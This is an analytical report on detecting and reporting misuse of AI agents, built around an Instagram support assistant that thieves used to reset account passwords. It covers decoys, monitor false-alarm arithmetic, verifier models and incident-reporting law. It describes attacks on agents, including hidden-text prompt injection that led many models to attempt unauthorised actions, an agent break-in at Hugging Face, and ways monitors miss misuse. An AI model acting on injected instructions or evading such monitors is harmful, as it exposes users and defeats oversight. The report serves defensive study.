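The difficulty is getting a thief to choose a decoy. If an operator hid a thousand decoys among a billion ordinary accounts and thieves chose at random, 20,225 thefts would hit an average of only 0.02 decoys. But some of Instagram's thieves wanted short usernames, and parable counted more than 100 hijacked high-value accounts. If one in 100 such accounts had been a decoy, 100 thefts would have had a 63% chance of hitting at least one (1 − 0.99^100).

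The tests need little beyond staff to maintain them. The decoys are a greater burden because the company has to hold back attractive usernames that customers want. Decoys are also useless against thieves who target particular people, such as a former partner.

### A warning to the old address, and a wait

The operator can let an owner like the tailor switch to a new address, but first send a warning to the old one and wait a few days. NIST requires services to notify all stored addresses after every account recovery and explain what to do if the recipient didn't request it. NIST also says recovery may involve long waits, though it doesn't prescribe one for this purpose.

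The wait makes the warning much more effective, because a thief needs only a few minutes to change a password and few owners read their email that quickly. Suppose Meta had imposed a three-day wait and 30% of owners had objected in time. The chance of at least one objection among the first ten victims would have been 97% (1 − 0.7^10). At 460 attempts a day, Meta would have received about 138 objections to each day's requests.

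Those objections would be easier to interpret than ordinary complaints, because each would come with the request that caused it. If staff had recognised the pattern within three days, no thief would have completed a takeover. Even if nobody had looked for a pattern, the 30% who objected would have kept their accounts, but the other 70% would have lost theirs after three days.

In the late-surge scenario, with about 5 attempts a day at first, Meta would have received one or two objections a day. Some genuine owners also object by mistake because they forget what they asked for. Meta could have overlooked such a small number of objections unless staff investigated each one.

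Warnings don't work when nobody reads them. The owners of a dormant account, like the Obama White House's, may not be watching for them, and an owner who has lost access to an old mailbox can't see them. It's worse if a thief has already replaced the owner's address, because a warning about the owner's attempt to recover the account then goes to the thief, who can object to the recovery. The operator can reduce this risk by also sending the warning to any address removed from the account in the past few weeks.

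The wait would burden honest users. A shop that sells through Instagram could lose three days of business, and a person whose account has already been stolen would have to leave it with the thief for three more days. An operator could apply the wait only to addresses it has never seen, so most owners would never encounter it.

### Alarms that estimate

All of these defences depend on knowing in advance what misuse looks like. Alarms based on statistics or a second model can respond to less definite signs, such as an odd tone, an unusual sequence of actions or a login from a new place. But they are sometimes wrong, and when misuse is rare, even a small error rate produces many false alarms.

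Suppose an assistant handles a million sessions a day, of which 460 are misuse, and a monitor catches 90% of the misuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of the honest sessions. The monitor raises 414 true alerts (460 × 0.9) and about 1,000 false ones (999,540 × 0.001), so 29% of its alerts are true. At five minutes each, checking them all takes about 118 hours a day, or the work of 15 people.

| Misuses in a million sessions | Misuse caught | Honest sessions flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
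|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 460 | 90% | 0.1% | 414 | 1,000 | 29% |
| 460 | 100% | 0.1% | 460 | 1,000 | 32% |
| 460 | 90% | 0.01% | 414 | 100 | 81% |
| 5 | 90% | 0.1% | 4.5 | 1,000 | 0.4% |

Catching every misuse would barely raise the share of alerts that are real, but cutting false alarms by a factor of ten would raise it to 81%. The last row shows the quiet weeks before a late surge, when staff would have to check more than 200 alerts to find one theft.

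As with complaints, the total number of alerts can be informative even if most of them are false. If independent false alerts averaged a thousand a day, the daily count would typically vary by about 32, so an extra 414 would be unmistakable, but an extra 4.5 would be too few to detect.

Reading sessions at random works less well. A random audit of 1,000 of the million sessions has a 37% chance of including at least one of the 460 misuses (1 − 0.99954^1,000). For a 95% chance, the operator would have to read about 6,500. If there were only 5 misuses, an audit of 1,000 sessions would have a 0.5% chance of including one. The auditor also has to recognise a theft, and the request 404 Media published looked like one a real owner might type.

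A smaller audit does better if the operator chooses the sessions well. Suppose 2,000 of the million sessions ended with a link to an unverified address, and these included all 460 thefts. An auditor who read ten of the 2,000 at random would have about a 93% chance of seeing at least one theft.

### Can a second model do the checking?

In a growing number of designs, one model checks another's actions. In *The Verifier Tax* (2026), a model reviews each step that a customer-service agent proposes. It is instructed to approve tools that only search for data, but to reject changes to the database if the agent hasn't yet confirmed the customer's identity or email.

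That instruction might not have helped at Instagram, because the attackers did confirm an email address, by typing in the code that the assistant had sent there. A reviewing model would have had to notice that the address wasn't the owner's. It might have done so with access to the account record, but a fixed rule would have compared the address with that record every time.

*ToolFence* (2026) uses a model to judge whether each action follows from an authenticated user's original request, and to refuse when this is unclear. The model can also check whether each value came from the user, another tool or the agent itself. This should help when the agent reads new instructions in a malicious email or web page. But Instagram's thieves asked for the reset themselves, so the action matched their request. Because a locked-out person isn't authenticated, the model would have had no trustworthy request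 to compare the reset with.

An operator also cannot rely on the agent to refuse. Mellafe Zuvic reports tests in which hidden text presented an unauthorised action as part of the user's task. Twelve cheaper models, of the kind companies might use for large volumes of customer traffic, attempted the action 60% of the time on average, while fifteen leading models did so 19% of the time.

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) presents a system that checks for incidents after each step an agent takes and responds to them. A person writes a short rule in ordinary language that specifies which tool to watch, what counts as an incident and how to repair the damage. For example, one rule requires the agent to delete the copy if a sensitive file is copied into an unprotected folder. The agent itself judges whether the incident has happened. If it has, the agent makes the repair, abandons the task and writes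 a new rule to block similar plans.

The researchers tested AIR with OpenAI's GPT-5 on agents that wrote and ran code, did household tasks in a simulation, or used a web browser. They gave the agents risky tasks and judged by hand whether an incident had occurred. AIR detected 542 of 567 incidents in the code tests (96%), all 143 in the simulated home, and 44 of 47 in the browser (94%).

These results probably overstate how well AIR would find unfamiliar misuse, because the researchers wrote the rules from the test sets' descriptions of the risks. When GPT-5 wrote the rules, with examples to follow, the detection rates were 85%, 96% and 89%. Some of its rules were too narrow. For instance, one about a metal fork in a microwave might miss other dangerous objects.

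AIR raised no false alarms in 85 safe tasks (50 in the simulated home and 35 in the browser). That is encouraging, but a system with a false-alarm rate of 3.5% would still have about a 5% chance of raising none in 85 tasks. At that rate, it would raise about 35,000 false alarms in a million safe sessions. A company would need a much larger test before using AIR on that scale.

The checks also made safe tasks take about 1.4 times as long, for example 91 seconds instead of 65 in the browser. Xiao and colleagues suggest using a smaller, faster model in parallel to reduce the delay.

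Instagram could have used an AIR rule to instruct its assistant to cancel any reset link sent to an unverified address. In the tests, agents recognised an incident in 7 to 12 seconds on average, depending on the setting, so the assistant might have cancelled some links before a thief could use them. But an operator who thought of that rule could have had the address checked before the link was sent. AIR's approach is more useful for harms that are hard to define in code.

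### Following the alert and missing the rest

Once an alarm goes off, the operator has to find out how far the misuse extends. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models do this on ten cloud computers that the researchers had attacked. Each model received a copy of the disk and the warnings from a security product, and had to reconstruct the attack and plan the repairs. Only 30–40% of the actions in these attacks had set off a warning, so the model had to look for the traces left by the rest.

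Security experts broke the ten cases down into 280 items to find or fix. Three of the models being tested also did the grading. On a sample that a human expert also graded, the models' scores and the expert's were within one point of each other 98% of the time, on scales of up to three points.

None of the 23 models fully solved any of the ten cases. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, averaged 79% for finding problems and 66% for planning repairs, excluding one case that it refused on safety grounds. The models were good at tracing what the warnings pointed to, averaging 75% for finding the attackers' files, programs and network connections, but they averaged only 59% for finding the hidden arrangements that would let the attackers return.

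Developers have released stronger models since then, and newer versions generally did better in the tests. A conventional scanner that used no model did far worse, finding 44% of the attackers' files and connections and only 2% of the hidden arrangements.

A general checklist also helped. Wang and colleagues wrote down how experienced investigators work, without revealing anything about the ten cases. With the checklist, Claude Opus 4.7's score for finding hidden arrangements rose from 68% to 88%. But another model, GLM-5.1, did 12 percentage points worse on one case, perhaps because it stopped looking once it finished the checklist.

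An operator first alerted by a defaced celebrity account could make the same mistake, so its guidance should require a search of every recent reset, not just the famous account's history.

Finding a problem doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. A participant in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe said it was unclear what the plan was once a monitor had found an anomaly. OpenAI's staff let their hacking test continue after the alert of 27 June. An operator therefore needs a named person with the authority to switch off the tool, and a rule about when to do it.

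Some responses are mild enough to use even when most alerts are false. After the takeovers, Meta required the owners of all potentially affected accounts to prove their identity before logging in again. An operator could require the same proof after each alert. In the example with 1,000 false alerts a day, that many honest users would face an extra step, but none would lose an account.

### What developers reveal about their monitoring

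Developers' own accounts, such as Anthropic's report on the Claude Code spying campaign, show that monitoring can catch misuse, but not how much it misses.

Rao and colleagues cite Kevin Klyman, who found little public information about how developers respond when users break their rules. They also discuss Clio, an Anthropic tool that looks for patterns across many conversations. Its makers warn that it can't show for certain what a user intended, and that its findings may not apply to other companies' systems.

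An operator could produce better evidence by planting known cases of misuse. If staff secretly insert 200 staged cases into the traffic and the monitor flags 150, it has caught 75% of them. The result would apply only to misuse that resembles the staged cases, but a company could publish it and the number of false alarms without revealing anything about its customers. Dehghantanha proposes several other measures an operator could calculate from an agent's records, including the share of its actions that are unsafe and the time taken to contain an attack.

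### Watching where thieves trade their methods

Thieves sometimes discuss their methods where others can read them. According to Engadget's summary of 404 Media's reporting, Telegram users were talking about the Instagram flaw in March. If Meta's staff had seen those messages by the end of that month, they would have had at least 17 days to fix the bug before the first recorded takeover. If they had seen only the videos that circulated in the last days of May, they would have gained a few days at most.

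Even a few days could have made a large difference in a late surge, but the method isn't dependable. It works only if the thieves talk, somebody from the company is in the right group, and that person believes them. It would have missed a few thieves who kept their technique to themselves.

Most rumours about stolen accounts are probably false or out of date, but an analyst can check each one quickly using test accounts. Suppose an analyst collects 200 supposed methods in a month and only two work. Trying them all on the company's own accounts, at ten minutes each, would take about 33 hours.

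An operator could also check advertisements for stolen accounts. The Next Web reports that hackers advertised stolen Instagram usernames on the same Telegram channels where they shared the method. An analyst could look up each advertised name in the company's records and see how control of the account last changed. If ten of the accounts had all gone through the new recovery tool within a week, the analyst would have good reason to suspect the tool.

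### How much must an operator read?

The main objection to monitoring is that it can turn into surveillance. People tell support agents about illnesses, debts and violent partners, and a company that stores every conversation to catch thieves creates sensitive records that are themselves worth stealing. Participants in NIST's workshops worried about this, and Rao and colleagues list privacy among the barriers to monitoring. Removing names may not be enough, since the time and details of an agent's actions can identify the person who used it.

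The objection is much weaker against the most reliable defences. The authorisation check needs only two addresses, not the text of any conversation. The nightly search needs a few fields, and the operator can replace each address in them with a hash, a scrambled code that is always the same for the same address. The program can then tell whether two addresses match without storing either in readable form. Test accounts and decoys involve no customer data until a thief appears.

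Model-based monitors are the most intrusive because they have to read what people write. An operator can limit this by giving the monitor only what it needs. *ToolFence*, for instance, passes its judge no more than 400 characters from each piece of evidence. Clio reports patterns instead of individual conversations, so a summary might show 460 resets to unfamiliar addresses but would probably hide a single one.

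Full records are the hardest to justify keeping. Investigators may need them to understand an attack that nobody foresaw, but nearly all the people in them are honest customers. One compromise is to keep the short fields for a long time and delete full conversations soon after they end, unless something about them looks wrong. Investigators would still sometimes need a conversation that the company had already deleted.

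### Misuse that breaks no rule

The thief who controls Mia's mailbox passes the authorisation check because the link goes to the right address, and no rule about addresses could distinguish the thief from Mia. *Agenra* (2026) describes a language for writing such rules. Its software checks every action against the operator's policy, and part of it comes with mathematical proofs, but the paper acknowledges that the software can't enforce a requirement the operator forgot to include.

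Sometimes every action in a case of misuse is allowed on its own. Suppose a shop's agent may refund any order under $50 that a customer reports missing. Someone who makes 40 such claims in a month has followed the rules each time. The fraud is visible only in the total, so an operator that checks one request at a time will pay all 40 refunds.

Once the shop notices the trick, it can add a limit of, say, three refunds a month. The next case will then be easy to stop, though the limit will also deny refunds to a few honest customers with a bad courier. Much of monitoring may consist of finding such cases and turning them into rules. Until somebody finds the first case, the shop has to rely on statistics, a model's judgement or a complaint.

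It can also be unclear whether anything wrong has happened. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that an agent may faithfully carry out dangerous instructions from a trusted user who has logged in properly. Whether that counts as a security incident depends on which threats the operator meant to guard against. An employee who asks an agent to copy the customer list might be preparing a mailing or planning to join a competitor, and the log would look the same either way.

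Misuse of this kind is hard to detect because it is rare compared with legitimate work that looks similar. Anthropic's staff had to distinguish spies from the many programmers and security testers who use Claude Code for similar technical tasks, and no fixed rule could have done that without also blocking legitimate customers.

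## What would make operators look, and tell others what they find?

State data-breach laws are the reason the public knows how many Instagram accounts Meta's tool may have given away. No AI law required Meta to publish the figure. California passed the first breach law in 2002, long before companies deployed AI agents. The details vary by state, but if an outsider gets certain kinds of personal data, such as a password to an online account, the company holding the data must generally tell the people affected and, in many states, the attorney general.

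The public listing by the Office of the Maine Attorney General describes the breach only as "Other" and leaves the type of information taken blank. The only sign of an AI system is the file name of the attached letter, which includes the words "AI Support Tool". Anyone searching such listings for misused agents would have to open the attachments.

### A clock that starts at discovery

Maine gives a company 30 days to notify victims after it becomes aware of a breach and has identified its scope. Meta planned to send its notices on 19 June, 19 days after it discovered the takeovers and well within the limit. If it had discovered them on 18 April, the 30 days would have started six weeks earlier. A company that finds misuse in a day and one that takes 44 days can both comply fully, and the deadline never starts for a company that never finds it. Maine also requires a prompt investigation, but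 only once the company knows of a breach.

Europe's data-protection law, the GDPR, is stricter. A company has 72 hours after becoming aware of a breach to tell the data-protection authority, and it must keep its security appropriate to the risk. Under the law's preamble, companies should have measures to establish immediately whether a breach has happened. Many of the Instagram victims probably lived outside the United States, so Meta may well have had to report to a European authority too, but authorities don't normally publish these reports.

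### What the AI laws add

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed reporting duties written for AI. *Article 73*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider of a "high-risk" system to report serious incidents to a national authority. The provider is the company that puts the system on the market or into service under its own name. For the Instagram tool, that was Meta. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and violations of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

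The provider has to report as soon as it establishes a likely link between the system and the harm, and no later than 15 days after it or the operator becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or for certain infringements that affect several countries. As with breach laws, the deadline runs from when somebody notices the incident. The European Commission's consultation notice *AI Act* (2025) lists early detection of risks as one aim of the duty, but Article 73 by itself doesn't make anyone look for incidents.

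Article 73 would not have applied to the Instagram takeovers. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring and border control, but not the recovery of social media accounts. The article also took effect only on 2 August 2026, two months after Meta switched off the tool. Even for a high-risk system, Pustozerova and colleagues point out, a compromise triggers the duty only if it leads to harm. A flaw like EchoLeak would not trigger it unless somebody exploited the flaw and caused harm of the listed kinds.

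In July 2026 the European Union changed the timetable through amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. They postponed the rules that define and govern high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. They did not change the date of Article 73, so the duty to report is in force. But companies probably have little to report under it before December 2027, because the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not yet apply. Systems already on the market by then will mostly stay exempt unless their design changes significantly.

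Article 72 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a duty to look for misuse. It requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform in use. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan. Mengesha and colleagues note that the Act doesn't specify how to analyse the data, so a provider could formally comply while using a method that would miss a slow series of thefts.

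The postponed rules include a requirement to keep logs for at least six months. It would not have covered Meta's tool either, but with six months of logs, investigators in June 2026 could have looked back to the first recorded takeover, or even to the March rollout.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose AI models powerful enough to pose "systemic risk". act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, including 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, but Article 55 still binds any company with such a model. Article 55 probably would not have covered the Instagram takeovers, since Meta blames code outside the model.

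Two American states have passed narrower laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These include catastrophic harm, and theft of a model or loss of control over it that leads to death or injury. New York's RAISE Act will impose a similar duty from 2027. A stolen Instagram account is far below the threshold of either law. Mengesha and colleagues observe that both laws apply to only a handful of developers and do not require public disclosure of the incidents.

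| Law | Who reports | Deadline | Does the public see the report? | Would it have covered the Instagram takeovers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maine's breach law | Company holding the data | 30 days after it knows of the breach and its scope | Yes | Yes |
| GDPR | Company that controls the data | 72 hours after it becomes aware | Normally not | Probably, for European users |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | 2, 10 or 15 days after it or the operator becomes aware | No | No |
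| AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | No | Doubtful |
| SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Only in anonymous yearly summaries, from 2027 | No |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Large developer of frontier models | 72 hours after it determines that an incident occurred | No | No |

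### Who pays for a stolen account

When a thief uses a stolen credit card in the United States, federal law limits the cardholder's loss to $50. Banks and shops bear the rest, which gives banks a reason to trace where thieves got the numbers. The owner of a stolen Instagram account has no such protection. The Nebraska Attorney General's *Attorney General Hilgers Joins Bipartisan Coalition Calling on Meta* describes how hijackers read owners' private messages, pose as the owners to cheat their contacts, and post publicly in their names.

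Suppose, for illustration, that a stolen account costs its owner $200 in time and lost business but costs the operator only $10 in extra support. Then 20,225 thefts would cost the owners about $4 million and the operator about $200,000. A team that searches the logs every night and runs test accounts might cost $500,000 a year, which would be worth paying only if the operator had to compensate the owners.

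Real operators have other reasons to care, including bad publicity and lost customers. Meta also seems to have intended to check the addresses all along, so a stronger incentive might not have prevented the bug. But it could have led Meta to do the search that would have found the bug.

### What companies tell investors

Companies listed on US stock exchanges must describe the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, so if misuse cost them much, their filings ought to mention it. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing 9,001 AI incidents with 18,229 filings from 328 companies. It sorted both into 24 types of risk, such as security flaws or discrimination, and found 1,901 incidents for which a company involved had filed reports before and after the incident.

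In half of the 1,901 incidents (950), the company had disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. In 845, it had disclosed the risk both times. Filings covered the relevant risk for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Companies themselves reported 33 of the incidents (1.7%).

These results fit the idea that companies disclose what may cost them money. Fraud is an exception among the risks one would expect to hurt a company. Its risk type was missing from the filings in 42% of cases, and Allmendinger and colleagues explain that in most of these an outsider or a user had misused the system, so the scam's victims bore the loss. But the study measures disclosure, not cost, so it can't prove that the incidents missing from the filings cost the company little.

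The Instagram takeovers count as "covered" in the study, but their case shows that this label can mean little. Meta's annual report of January 2026 had warned of "prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents". Meta repeated the warning in its next filing with some changes, such as writing that its AI projects "have introduced" vulnerabilities rather than that they "may introduce" them.

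By Meta's own dates, the filing can't have been a response to the takeovers, although it sounds like an admission. It is dated 30 April, 13 days after the first recorded takeover and a month before Meta says it discovered the takeovers. An investor who read both documents would have learned that Meta's agents might be insecure, but not that thieves were using one at the time.

More generally, a company's own experience rarely seems to prompt its warnings about AI risks. Allmendinger and colleagues counted 972 occasions when a company began to disclose a type of AI risk. Only 6% came within a year after an incident of that type at the same company. Most companies added the warnings around the same time, after the release of ChatGPT.

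Interpreting the existing rules more strictly probably wouldn't help the owners of stolen accounts. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that a single incident at a very large company may be too small to matter to investors, and 20,225 accounts are a tiny share of Instagram's users. They propose that public authorities make such harms expensive for companies, for instance through fines, so that investors would want to know about them.

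### Paying outsiders to find the flaw

Many technology companies pay "bug bounties" to people who privately report security flaws. In a review of its 2022 programme, Meta described a flaw in how Facebook users recovered accounts by phone number. An attacker could have reset passwords and taken over accounts that lacked two-factor authentication, much as happened on Instagram in 2026. Meta paid the researcher, Yaala Abdellah, $163,000, fixed the flaw and found no evidence that anyone had abused it.

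Whoever found the Instagram bug could have hoped for a large bounty for reporting it. The thieves boasted of usernames worth more than half a million dollars, but they had to find buyers and risk prosecution, so reporting the bug might have been the better choice for some of them. A bounty still works only if someone willing to report the flaw finds it, and it doesn't identify earlier victims.

Bounties often exclude problems that are not ordinary software bugs, such as a model that strangers can prompt to break its instructions. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes three changes. Researchers would report AI flaws on a standard form and follow agreed rules when testing. Developers would accept reports about a broad range of flaws and promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow those rules. A shared system would then pass each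 report to every company the flaw might affect.

The third change would help small operators most, such as shops that rent the same support agent. If a customer of one shop found that the agent gave refunds to strangers, a shared system could warn the other shops. It would have made little difference for Instagram, because Meta ran both the tool and the accounts.

In *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) examined two public AI incident databases and found that reporting to both was voluntary and unrewarded. They believe this leads to under-reporting, and they recommend laws that require or encourage reports in particular sectors.

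### California's suit against OpenAI

Courts can also make a company pay for misuse it could have prevented. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. The state alleged that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported.

The case will show how a court treats warnings that a company received but misjudged. OpenAI's staff let the test continue after the alert of 27 June, and California could use that alert as evidence that the company should have foreseen the danger. A company with no monitoring would have no such alert, so a ruling that relied heavily on this one might lead other companies to monitor less. They would have a reason to monitor more if a court treated the absence of monitoring as negligent in itself.

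A victory for California would not automatically help someone who lost an Instagram account. Hugging Face could show from its own logs when the intruders came and what they did, but an account owner has no logs. A loss of a few hundred dollars also rarely justifies a lawsuit, so these victims would need a class action or an attorney general who sued on behalf of them all.

### Objections to heavier duties

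Requiring reports only of confirmed misuse would keep companies from flooding regulators with false alarms. If the law required a report for every alert, a monitor that raises 1,000 false alerts a day would produce 365,000 useless reports a year. If it required reports only of confirmed misuse, all the Instagram takeovers would have meant one report. Article 73 lets a provider send an incomplete report first and finish it later, so staff don't have to choose between speed and accuracy.

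Reports may also reveal flaws before anyone has fixed them. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone might even attack a company to force it to disclose confidential information in the resulting report. They suggest that, to protect privacy, the level of detail could depend on whether a report is meant for publication, for reproducing the incident or for a court case. An operator could give the authority a full account at once and publish the attack method only after fixing the flaw. The number of victims and the dates seldom help an attacker, and Meta had already disabled its tool when it filed those details.

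The complaint that nobody will analyse the reports is harder to answer. Mengesha and colleagues write that incident reports under the AI Act reach different parts of the EU system, and that no authority has a mandate to combine or publish them. The reports may still end up in nearly the same place, because national authorities must pass every serious incident on to the Commission, and since the Omnibus, providers of high-risk systems on very large platforms have to report directly to the Commission's AI Office. Combining the reports would then mostly require staff and willingness. Publishing even four facts about each incident (when it began, when the operator noticed, who noticed first and how many people it harmed) would answer questions that can't be answered from any current source.

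The most serious objection is that punishing companies for the misuse they find gives them a motive not to look. The strength of that motive depends on how the penalty works. With a flat fine for each incident, a company that looks and finds misuse will certainly pay, while one that doesn't look pays only if somebody else exposes it. Considering the fine alone, a company is then always better off not looking.

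A fine for each victim can reverse this. At 460 takeovers a day, an operator that searched its logs every night would pay for 460 victims. An operator that didn't look would eventually owe fines for 20,225, but only if the misuse came to light. If the chance of that is *q*, it should expect to pay for 20,225 × *q* victims. Leaving aside the cost of the search, looking is therefore cheaper whenever *q* is above 2.3%.

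A company that has already neglected the problem has less reason to look. After 30 days there would be 13,800 victims. If the company thought outsiders had a 50% chance of ever exposing the misuse, looking now would cost it 13,800 fines, while staying ignorant would cost about 10,100 on average. A discount of 27% or more for companies that report themselves would make looking cheaper again.

EU aviation rules go further than a discount by protecting people who report safety problems from punishment, except in cases of gross negligence. The rules, which Pustozerova and colleagues cite, combine compulsory and voluntary reporting and remove identifying details from the reports. Under a similar rule for AI agents, an operator could report a bug like Meta's without fear of a fine, but would still face one if its staff had seen the thefts and let them continue.
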